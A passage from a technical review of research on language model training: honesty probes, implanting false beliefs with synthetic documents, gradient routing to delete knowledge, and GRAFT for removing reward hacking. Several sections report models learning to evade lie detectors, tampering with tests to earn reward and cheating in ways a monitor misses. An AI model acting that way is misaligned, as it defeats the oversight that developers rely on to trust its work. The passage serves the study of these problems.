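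Cundy and Gleave's detector also read a frozen model, yet their models learned to evade it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the rest of their reward favoured lying, since their judges gave an undetected lie twice as many points as the truth. Nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured false claims in themselves, so a model that fooled the probes gained no more than one that corrected its mistakes. Prasad and colleagues report that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, and acknowledge that further training might change this. A company that trains a model for customer satisfaction, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, would create conditions more like Cundy and Gleave's.

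They also estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 steps of training, while using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000. Savings that large give developers a strong reason to train on probes, despite the risk to monitoring.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Rewards for honesty are meant to make a model report what it already believes. If the belief is wrong, developers need to change it, and early work assumed they should first find where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts the model knew.

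They located the facts with causal tracing. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time, leaving the noise in the input. If restoring certain layers raises the probability again, those layers carry information about the fact.

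They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer, to make GPT-J give a false answer instead. The edits did not work best at the layers where causal tracing located each fact, so tracing did not show where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer where ROME's developers recommend editing GPT-J, edits were even slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. ROME could change most facts by editing nearly any layer the researchers tried.

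Hase and colleagues also made the editing task resemble causal tracing by adding noise to the input and editing the weights to restore the correct answer. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but the researchers still did better by ignoring them and always editing an early or middle layer.

This is possible partly because tracing finds activations, while editing changes weights. A network can compute a fact in one place and override it in another, so a developer who has found the activations that carry a belief can't assume she knows which weights to change or to protect from training on reward.

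The main measure of success in these experiments was the probability of the new answer. An edit that scores well has changed the model's reply to a prompt but may have changed little else.

### Testing whether an implanted belief is a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Believe It or Not*: a model believes a fact deeply if it uses the fact in related tasks, holds on to it when challenged, and represents it like the facts it learned in ordinary training. They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

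The paper compared three methods of getting a model to treat a fact as true. The simplest was a system prompt that presented the fact as convincingly as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, makes targeted changes to a model's weights, as ROME does. In the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. Developers then train the target model to predict these documents. Pretraining uses the same learning signal, so the model learns the fact in much the way it learned everything else.

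One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, explain safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks didn't state the false fact, but a model that believed it should complete them differently. Prompted models and models trained on the documents usually applied the implanted facts in tests like these, except for some of the most implausible ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit generally did not.

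Prompted models often gave up a false fact under pressure, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was wildly implausible. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, and the models trained on documents often tried to persuade it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six false facts, letting it reason for longer made almost no difference.

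Testing whether a model keeps an implanted belief when challenged makes sense as a comparison with true facts learned in pretraining. Models defend those facts too, and they should keep doing so when a user insists that Paris is in Spain. But beliefs are also supposed to change with evidence, and a model that keeps a false belief through four turns of good arguments might seem dogmatic. The test doesn't show that the implanted belief responds to evidence as well as it should.

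Some results were also inconsistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. There may be no simple answer to whether this model believed the law.

The researchers then fitted a standard truth probe to statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. In both prompted models and models trained on documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the false fact was among the most implausible. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the tests under pressure that prompted models don't really believe the false fact. If they are right, passing a truth probe is weak evidence of belief. Another possible interpretation is that the prompt did change the model's belief and the challenges changed it back.

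A stricter test checked whether any linear probe could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, fitted a probe on every subject except one, and tested it on that one. With document training, the probe still identified most of the false facts. It missed all the false facts about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Where the probe succeeded, it may have detected traces of surprise rather than disbelief, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

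These experiments planted falsehoods, whereas developers would usually want to replace a false belief with a true one. That may be easier, because document training worked least well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, and a true claim should fit better with the rest of what the model knows. But an error that a model has learned from thousands of sources, and that many of its other beliefs depend on, could be as hard to remove as a basic scientific fact.

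### Side effects on other beliefs

Correcting a belief should also change the beliefs that depend on it, but no others. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this with probes. For example, a model that learns that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs consistently changed in the right direction, but unrelated ones changed too. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones didn't always change much.

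Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for more general damage by asking models whether things were real or fictional. The test included real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

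Sutradhar and Roger's own method avoids most of this damage. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they put the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt. They wanted the model to treat anything in that place as something it already knew. They then gave it facts from outside its training. In 9% of its responses to simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

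To check whether the model was only playing along, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a layer's activations correspond to. When the original model processed answers that relied on a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in its middle layers. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. Still, the trained model held its beliefs less firmly than models trained on documents about a single fact, giving them up more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed.

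The researchers also added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the measured rate of belief, in some tests to the level reached by training on a single fact. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward was nearly the same as their measure of belief, which makes the improvement harder to trust. A model that still treated the fact as an instruction could earn the reward by not mentioning the prompt. The lens readings are better evidence because the reward didn't depend on them, and they stayed low after this training.

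### When training on documents changes conduct

Developers who hope to correct beliefs without touching desires also need to know how training affects a model's values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training conversations, but the training also changed their behaviour on a separate test for gender bias. Political views combine claims about the world with preferences about it, and training on these conversations gives a model both at once.

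Training on synthetic documents can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents that agree with Claude's constitution, a statement of how the company wants Claude to behave. It also trains them on good responses to difficult questions and with reinforcement learning. All three steps made Claude less likely to misbehave in test scenarios that differed from its training.

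In another experiment, Anthropic studied an earlier stage of training that uses a Model Spec, which also describes intended behaviour. Models trained with different Model Specs at this stage could end up with different values, even when their later training on examples of good behaviour was identical.

These results complicate Byrnes's plan to train beliefs by prediction and desires by reward. Training a model to predict documents about how an AI behaves may give it beliefs about what an AI like itself would do. Because a language model acts by producing text, such beliefs can directly affect what it does. A stop-gradient that kept reward from changing the model's beliefs wouldn't prevent this, since training on documents involves no reward.

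## How gradient routing works, and what knowledge it has localised

To correct or protect a belief, developers need to know which weights hold it, and searching a trained network for those weights has had poor results. Hase and colleagues, for instance, found that causal tracing didn't help them choose where to edit a fact. Gradient routing makes the search unnecessary, because developers decide before training which parts of the network will learn from which data.

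*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Researchers have mostly used it to confine knowledge of one subject, such as virology, to a part of a language model that they can then delete. Knowledge of virology consists of beliefs, so these experiments separate some beliefs from others and do not involve desires. They show how far separate updates can produce separate parts, which any attempt to divide beliefs from desires by routing would depend on.

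### Masking the learning signal

Each quantity inside a network affects the loss through the quantities that the network computes from it. Backpropagation adds up those effects. Gradient routing multiplies each effect by a weight before adding it:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

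Here L is the loss, v is some quantity in the network, and the sum covers every quantity u that the network computes directly from v. Each connection from v to u has a weight α, which developers can set differently for every data point. The tildes mark derivatives that already include these weights, so a weight of 0 stops the gradient from travelling further back along that path. If every α is 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation.

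Suppose that raising v by 1 raises one quantity by 2 and another by 5, and that the loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. The ordinary gradient for v is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. A weight of 0 on the connection from v to the second quantity reduces the gradient to 6. A weight of −0.75 reduces it to 6 − 3.75 = 2.25. A negative weight makes the network learn the opposite of what it would ordinarily learn from the data through that connection.

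In practice, developers can do this with one line of code after each layer they want to control:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's activation, a, and `detach` is the stop-gradient described earlier, sg. In symbols, x = m·a + (1 − m)·sg(a), where m is the mask. Whatever the value of m, x equals a, so the mask doesn't change the network's output. But the gradient passing back through a is multiplied by m.

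The loss doesn't change either. Developers who train on a probe penalise the network for what the probe finds, whereas developers who use routing let the network learn the material and choose where in the network that learning happens. A blog post also titled *Gradient Routing* argues that routing therefore avoids teaching a network to exploit flaws in its labels. This seems right for a fixed collection of text. A wrong label sends an update to the wrong place, but making labels wrong does not lower the network's loss.

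### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The first experiment used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and a decoder reconstructed the image from them. Cloud and colleagues let images of the digits 0 to 4 train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. They also penalised large values among the 32 numbers, which encouraged the encoder to leave a number at zero unless it was useful.

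To find out whether the halves had really specialised, they trained two more decoders, which they call certificates. Each certificate tries to reconstruct every digit from one half of the code. Like a probe, it learns from the code without changing it. If the main decoder can reconstruct a 3 and the certificate for the bottom half can't, the bottom half holds little usable information about 3s. The table gives the average error per pixel for that certificate:

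| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalty | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalty, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, and only images of 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and the penalty, the certificate reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. Without the penalty, the halves didn't separate as intended, and the certificate failed on every digit.

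The last row matters most for separating beliefs from desires, because completely separating the updates did not separate the representations. That autoencoder never saw a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in training, yet the certificate could reconstruct those digits from its code as well as any others. Handwritten digits are made of similar strokes, so a code that can describe a 9 can also describe a 4. The researchers needed an extra pressure to separate the representations, and they call this particular split "unnatural" for the network. They got a similar split in a classifier for 100 kinds of image, but its accuracy dropped considerably.

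### From one word to a subject

Language models are harder to divide because developers can't list everything that belongs to a subject. Cloud and colleagues began with a single word, "California", in a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever it was the next word, they let the learning signal in layers 6 to 18 reach only the first number in the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. After training, the model associated that number most strongly with "California", but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento were also near the top, although the researchers hadn't routed them. They could make the model write about California by adding a single value to that number.

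They then tried to remove a whole subject from a model with 28 million parameters that learned from children's stories. The unwanted subject, or forget data, was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. The other stories were the retain data. They call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add 64 new neurons to each of five layers.
2. Route: on chosen words in the forest stories, let the new neurons learn as usual, and multiply the learning signal for the original neurons in those layers by a smaller number, which can be as low as −0.75.
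3. Ablate: delete the new neurons after training, and train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The obvious alternative is data filtering, discarding the forest stories and training a new model on the rest. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods while varying how many forest stories were labelled. Both methods treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones. When every forest story was labelled, filtering worked best, in that training on 64 forest stories restored the least knowledge. When any labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more knowledge of the subject than filtering did, and this was still true after retraining.

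The routed models also became worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. To check that deleting neurons wasn't itself causing the forgetting, the researchers added and then deleted neurons in a model without routing. This had almost no effect.

In the paper's largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on a set of texts about hazardous biology and by 1.939 on general text, so at this point the deletion had harmed general ability more than knowledge of virology.

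The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. After this retraining, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above it on general text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so the model typically gave that token about 17% less probability than before in virology text and 3% less in general text. When the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, the increase on virology was still 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

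This is modest evidence. A 17% difference is far too small to show that the model's knowledge of virology was gone, and some of the difference may come from the repair, which trained the model on general text for longer than on virology. Later methods separate knowledge much more clearly, and they rely on an effect that Cloud and colleagues noticed in these first experiments.

### Why unlabelled data follows labelled data

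Routing could beat filtering when labels were missing, which is surprising because both methods let the model learn from the unlabelled forest stories in the ordinary way. Cloud and colleagues suggest an explanation they call absorption. Routing some of the data to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task. Those features also help the network predict similar data that was not routed. The network then makes smaller errors on that data, so training is less likely to create the same features elsewhere.

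This could work through the size of the learning signal, which shrinks as the network's prediction improves. Suppose the next word in an unlabelled story is "tree". The network computes a score for "tree" and converts it into a probability, and the learning signal for that score has a size of 1 minus the probability. If the original neurons alone would give "tree" a probability of 0.1, the signal would be 0.9. If the new neurons have already learned about trees from labelled stories and raise the probability to 0.9, the signal reaching the original neurons starts at only 0.1, a ninth as large.

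Absorption therefore requires the region to help with predictions on unlabelled data. DEMix, an earlier method that Cloud and colleagues tested, gives each type of data its own block of neurons and uses only one block at a time. The forest block was switched off for unlabelled forest stories, so the block for ordinary stories had to learn about forests by itself. When any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest block improved the model's predictions of forest stories, because the ordinary block had learned from many more stories.

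If absorption is reliable, developers don't need to identify every text about a dangerous subject, which would be almost impossible in the data for a large language model. But they have limited control over what a region absorbs. For example, Oregon ended up with California, although nobody had chosen to put them together.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

Cloud's team had masked the gradients of activations. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the gradients of parameters instead. They compute all the gradients normally, then set them to zero for the parameters they want to protect. They call this Selective Gradient Masking.

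In the two-weight network described earlier, a stop-gradient on the activation protected the first weight but not the second, because the signal reaches the second weight before it reaches the activation. If both weights belonged to the part of the network that shouldn't learn virology, a virology text could still change the second one. Setting the gradients of both weights to zero prevents this.

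Masking activations also distorts updates elsewhere, even to the parameters that are supposed to learn from the text, because earlier layers receive a gradient that omits some of the ways they affected the loss. Masking parameters avoids this because the mask is applied after the gradient has been computed through the whole network, so every parameter that changes gets its correct gradient.

In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserve a few neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) as forget parameters. Nearly everything else counts as retain parameters. They then sort the training data into three groups:

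| Data | Change to normal training | Forget parameters learn | Retain parameters learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Set the gradients of retain parameters to zero | Yes | No |
| Labelled retain | Set forget parameters to zero while the model predicts | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | None | Yes | Yes |

On labelled retain data, the retain parameters have to make predictions without the neurons that will later be deleted, so they can't come to depend on those neurons. The unlabelled group is for anything the developers can't classify with confidence. If it contains forget data, absorption is supposed to localise what the model learns from that data in the neurons that will be deleted.

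The first test used a model with 64 million parameters and 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, the data to be forgotten, then hid the labels of a varying share of the Spanish stories. At every share, the new method removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the 2024 version. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever some labels were missing, but the model's English was somewhat worse than with filtering. With 1% of Spanish stories unlabelled, the routed model finished training with about the same loss on English as the filtered model had after 80% of its training.

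### Measuring what leaks

How much do the retain parameters learn from Spanish stories that nobody labelled? Shilov and colleagues answer by comparison with ordinary models, which they train on the same English stories plus different amounts of Spanish. This tells them how much Spanish an ordinary model has to read to reach any given loss. They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the routed model read}}$$

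When 20% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, the routed model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the researchers deleted its forget parameters, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from every story the filter misses.

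For this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters, so the researchers hope it will keep falling as models grow. But all four models in that comparison were tiny by current standards.

The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting neurons can leave a model giving extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge survives. In most of the paper, the researchers correct for this by training an adjustment to the overall probability of each token, but they left this correction out of the leakage calculation for simplicity.

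Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. They took a model trained with perfect labels, turned off all the masks, and measured how strongly each new story would change each group of parameters relative to the parameters' size. Spanish stories mostly changed the forget parameters, as expected under absorption, and English stories mostly changed the retain parameters. However, both languages changed the retain parameters by similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, which would explain how the retain parameters could change this much while learning so little Spanish. The test shows that Spanish stories mostly update the forget parameters once the division between the two groups exists, but it doesn't show how that division forms when many labels are missing.

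### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate from other text than Spanish is from English, because an article about a hospital or a river may contain some biology. In their second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared routing with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

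Each result is the share of its training compute that an ordinary model could skip and still match the tested model's loss. For biology, the share was 99% for the routed model and 95% and 96% for the two filtered models, so all three had learned very little. For related subjects, it was 38% with routing, 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. The routed model therefore knew less biology than either filtered model, but it kept a good deal of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed.

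On general knowledge, the routed model was slightly worse than an ordinary one. Shilov and colleagues equate this shortfall to a 5% loss of compute in some places and 6% in others. The filtered models were better than the ordinary one because they trained on other articles in the time saved.

The researchers then tried to teach the models biology again. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, relearned it in 50 training steps. The routed model and the model trained with the strict filter each took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, and the model trained with the weak filter took 325. The routed model's slow recovery is good evidence that most of the knowledge was gone, since knowledge that a model has only stopped using tends to come back fast.

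A model that is worse at everything might also relearn slowly, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the routed model's. In this comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn the biology as the weakly filtered model. The routed model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

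These results measure loss, and models of this size are too weak to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous biology. The researchers present their work as a proof of concept, and they expect the method to leave a model vulnerable to anyone who puts the missing information in the prompt.

### A shared core with removable modules

Deleting a subject gives a developer a single model that lacks it for every user. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) wanted a model whose abilities they could switch on for some users and off for others. They added a small module to each layer for every restricted subject, alongside a large core that was always on. When the model trained on a text about virology, the core and the virology module made the prediction together. The module always learned from the text, but the core learned from it only some of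 the time. On ordinary text the core always learned, and the researchers sometimes switched on a random module too, so that the core would work with or without one.

How often the core learns from restricted topics strongly affects both the model's capability and how well its restricted knowledge is separated. Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. In a test on children's stories, when the core never learned from the restricted topics, the model scored 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. When the core always learned from them, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model also improved on topics it was supposed to forget. In their main tests, they let the core learn from 30% or 50% of the restricted batches, giving up some separation to get a more capable model.

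One routed model, with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. The researchers got similar results with a simpler method. They trained the core on ordinary text, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each subject. When every text has a correct label, training the parts one after another seems to give the same separation as routing. Dreamer 4 separates its world model from its final reinforcement learning in a similar way.

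The routed model worked well with several modules on at once, whereas the adapters usually interfered with one another. It also handled missing labels much better. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels for a 400-million-parameter model and let every part of it learn from the unlabelled text. With all its modules off, the model scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. (Even a model that has never read about viruses scores well above zero, because ordinary text teaches it grammar and general vocabulary.) The routed model scored 0.96 on ordinary text, against 0.99 for filtering.

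Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption, though they say they haven't tested that directly. They hid labels at random, as Shilov and colleagues did with Spanish, so the unlabelled texts were just like the labelled ones. But a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, which may be absorbed less well.

The same study trained the largest models so far, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, both routing and filtering left them further behind an ordinary model on the subjects they were meant to lack, while performance on ordinary text held up. The researchers think this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. The trend is encouraging, but they trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The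 largest routed model also did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches, which they made without reducing the amount of restricted text to compensate.

Modules of this kind suit a handful of broad subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) wanted to remove what a model had learned from any one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They argue that earlier routing methods are too coarse for this and prevent a model from learning across sources. The objection about learning across sources applies less to Roland and colleagues' design, whose core learns from all the training data at least some of the time.

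In each layer of Ghosal and colleagues' billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are always on, and each article also switches on its own fixed set of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Nobody specifies which facts go in which neurons, but a fact that occurs in only one article tends to be stored in that article's neurons, because few other articles use them and disturb what they have learned. Once those neurons predict the fact, the always-on neurons have little left to learn from it, much as in absorption. When the researchers switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article and kept those that appeared in several. A model retrained without the article behaved similarly.

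This shows that fine divisions are possible, but also that knowledge repeated across many sources in the training data stays in the shared part.

### What the division costs

All these methods have settings that developers need to get right. In their blog post, Cloud's team list the choice of words to route, the size of the region, the learning rates and the penalties, and say that this much tuning might be too expensive for larger models. They think that if gradient routing fails, the most likely reason is that a divided network performs too poorly to compete with an ordinary one. Selective Gradient Masking and the modules from Roland's team have since narrowed that performance gap, at least at the sizes tested.

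A region also needs enough weights to store what it must learn. *LACUNA* (2026) describes experiments in which personal information was added to the training of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but could change only a chosen share of the weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the information well enough to be useful. Both did with 5%, though not as well as models without the restriction.

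Shilov and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their Wikipedia model forgot biology thoroughly after the deletion, but it had been weak at biology even before, when an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. They reduced this figure to 30% by reserving 256 neurons per layer instead of 64 and letting biology articles train some of the shared weights. But the new model also retained more biology after the deletion, when an ordinary model could have matched it with 88% less compute, compared with 99% for the original version. A weak region matters little to someone who only wants to delete a subject. This trade-off would matter more in a system divided into beliefs and desires, which would have to keep both parts and use them together.

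Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate abilities that overlap heavily. For example, much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology.

They also don't know what happens to the division after pretraining. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback could strengthen or weaken it, and none of the language models described here had either kind of training. Cloud and colleagues did route a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour in a small gridworld, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to language models.

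## What gradient routing has done with unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

A tendency to behave in a certain way is the closest thing to a desire that anyone has routed. Unlike virology texts, which teach a model facts, reward teaches it which choices to make. By routing the updates that come from reward, developers may be able to put an unwanted tendency in one part of the network and then delete that part. Researchers have tried this with an agent in a tiny gridworld and with language models that learn to cheat. In both cases they recognised the bad behaviour only some of the time.

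### Two experts in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. An episode ended when the agent reached either one or had taken 32 steps. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they limited their own knowledge of where it went. Before each episode, they placed each of the two squares under oversight with a fixed probability. If the agent reached a square without oversight, the information available for training showed only that it had reached one of the two. The agent could see which squares had oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

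One approach is to give a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for any other arrival. An agent trained this way learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was nearer than the diamond and had no oversight. Discarding every episode with an unknown ending also failed. With less than 40% oversight, the agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained.

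For gradient routing, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for reaching either square. The agent had two small networks, called experts, and a gate that mixed their outputs:

$$\text{output}(s) = g(s)\,E_D(s) + (1 - g(s))\,E_G(s)$$

Here, s is the state of the grid, E_D and E_G are the diamond and ghost experts, and g is the gate's value, between 0 and 1. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, stop-gradients prevented the ghost expert from learning, and an extra loss pushed g towards 1. When it reached a ghost under oversight, only the ghost expert learned, and g moved towards 0. The whole network trained as usual on episodes with unknown endings. After training, the researchers fixed g at 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

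With 5% oversight, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by the other two methods with 30% oversight. Even with 1%, it had some success. It needed both the routing and the gate. Without routing, the experts didn't reliably specialise. With an equal mix of the two experts instead of a gate, they specialised early in training but later lost most of the difference between them.

The remaining agent almost never made a ghost its destination, but it did not avoid ghosts and would walk into one that lay on its shortest path to the diamond. This lowered its average return by about 0.2 compared with the best result of an agent trained on a random sample of episodes whose true endings were all known.

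Cloud and colleagues call this setting simplistic and narrow, and the agent had only 273,000 parameters. The method also works only if the expert that remains after the deletion behaves sensibly by itself. That expert may have learned to handle only some situations while the other expert handled the rest, in which case it now has to handle situations it never trained for. Developers can't simply fix this by training it further on reward, because that could change its tendencies again.

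The experiment also provides little evidence about separating desires from beliefs. Each expert received the whole grid and processed it independently, so the ghost expert presumably contained whatever it needed to find the ghost as well as the tendency to go there, and switching it off would have removed both.

### How GRAFT uses a monitor

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the developers did not intend. Its method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), is for developers whose monitor catches some kinds of hack and always misses others. If they penalise the hacks it catches, the model can switch to the hacks it misses, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell lies that their detector missed.

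GRAFT freezes the weights of an existing language model and adds two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together had 57 million, or about 0.7% of the total. They have no effect on the output at first. Each training step then works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward function scores every answer.
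2. The monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
3. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Unflagged answers update both adapters.
4. With the forget adapter off, the model also answers prompts from a separate "anchor" environment where it can't hack. These answers update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter. The anchor updates prepare the model for this, because they are the only part of training in which it runs without the adapter.

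The monitor determines which parameters an answer trains but doesn't change the answer's reward. A caught hack and a missed hack that earn the same reward are therefore reinforced equally, so training doesn't favour hacks that escape the monitor. Flagged answers count double because they train only half of the new parameters. Without the doubling, they would affect the model less, and the monitor would act like a mild penalty.

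GRAFT also changes how the model compares answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward. Suppose the model gives four answers to one prompt: two flagged hacks that earn 1, an honest solution that earns 1 and a failure that earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution scores 0.25 and the failure −0.75. Only these two answers train the retain adapter, and their scores add up to −0.5, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. The researchers found that this made the model less stable after the deletion. They therefore left flagged answers out of the average:

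$$\hat a_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{unflagged}})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{\text{all}}) + \epsilon}$$

Here r is an answer's reward, std is the standard deviation of all the rewards for the prompt, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the average falls to 0.5. Before the division, the honest solution and each flagged hack score 0.5, and the failure scores −0.5.

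GRAFT also modifies the optimiser. Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each parameter's step by an estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If GRAFT doubled a series of gradients from 3 to 6, Adam would divide by about 6 instead of 3, and the doubling would have no effect. GRAFT therefore estimates the size from what the gradients would have been without routing.

The type of adapter also matters. The researchers found that LoRA, a popular adapter that adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, separated behaviours less well than adapters made of separate neurons. Two LoRA corrections to the same matrix add together, so if each could be any matrix, the loss would depend only on their sum and every unflagged answer would change both in the same way. Separate neurons have their own input and output weights, so the two adapters can learn different things from the same answer.

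### Cheating on arithmetic puzzles

The first test of GRAFT used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and arithmetic puzzles written as code. In each puzzle, the model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes, so it can cheat by tampering with the test or the problem. The monitor caught every case of one blatant kind of tampering and no cases of any other kind.

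Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples to produce a base model, which cheated on 4.7% of puzzles. When they trained it on reward alone, it cheated on most puzzles, and two of the three runs collapsed. When they penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in ways the monitor could catch, but on about 26% of puzzles it cheated in a way the monitor missed. A developer who relied on the monitor might conclude that this model never cheated. When the researchers chose the best of the models trained without GRAFT, using only the measures a developer would have, they picked a penalised model that cheated 28% of the time.

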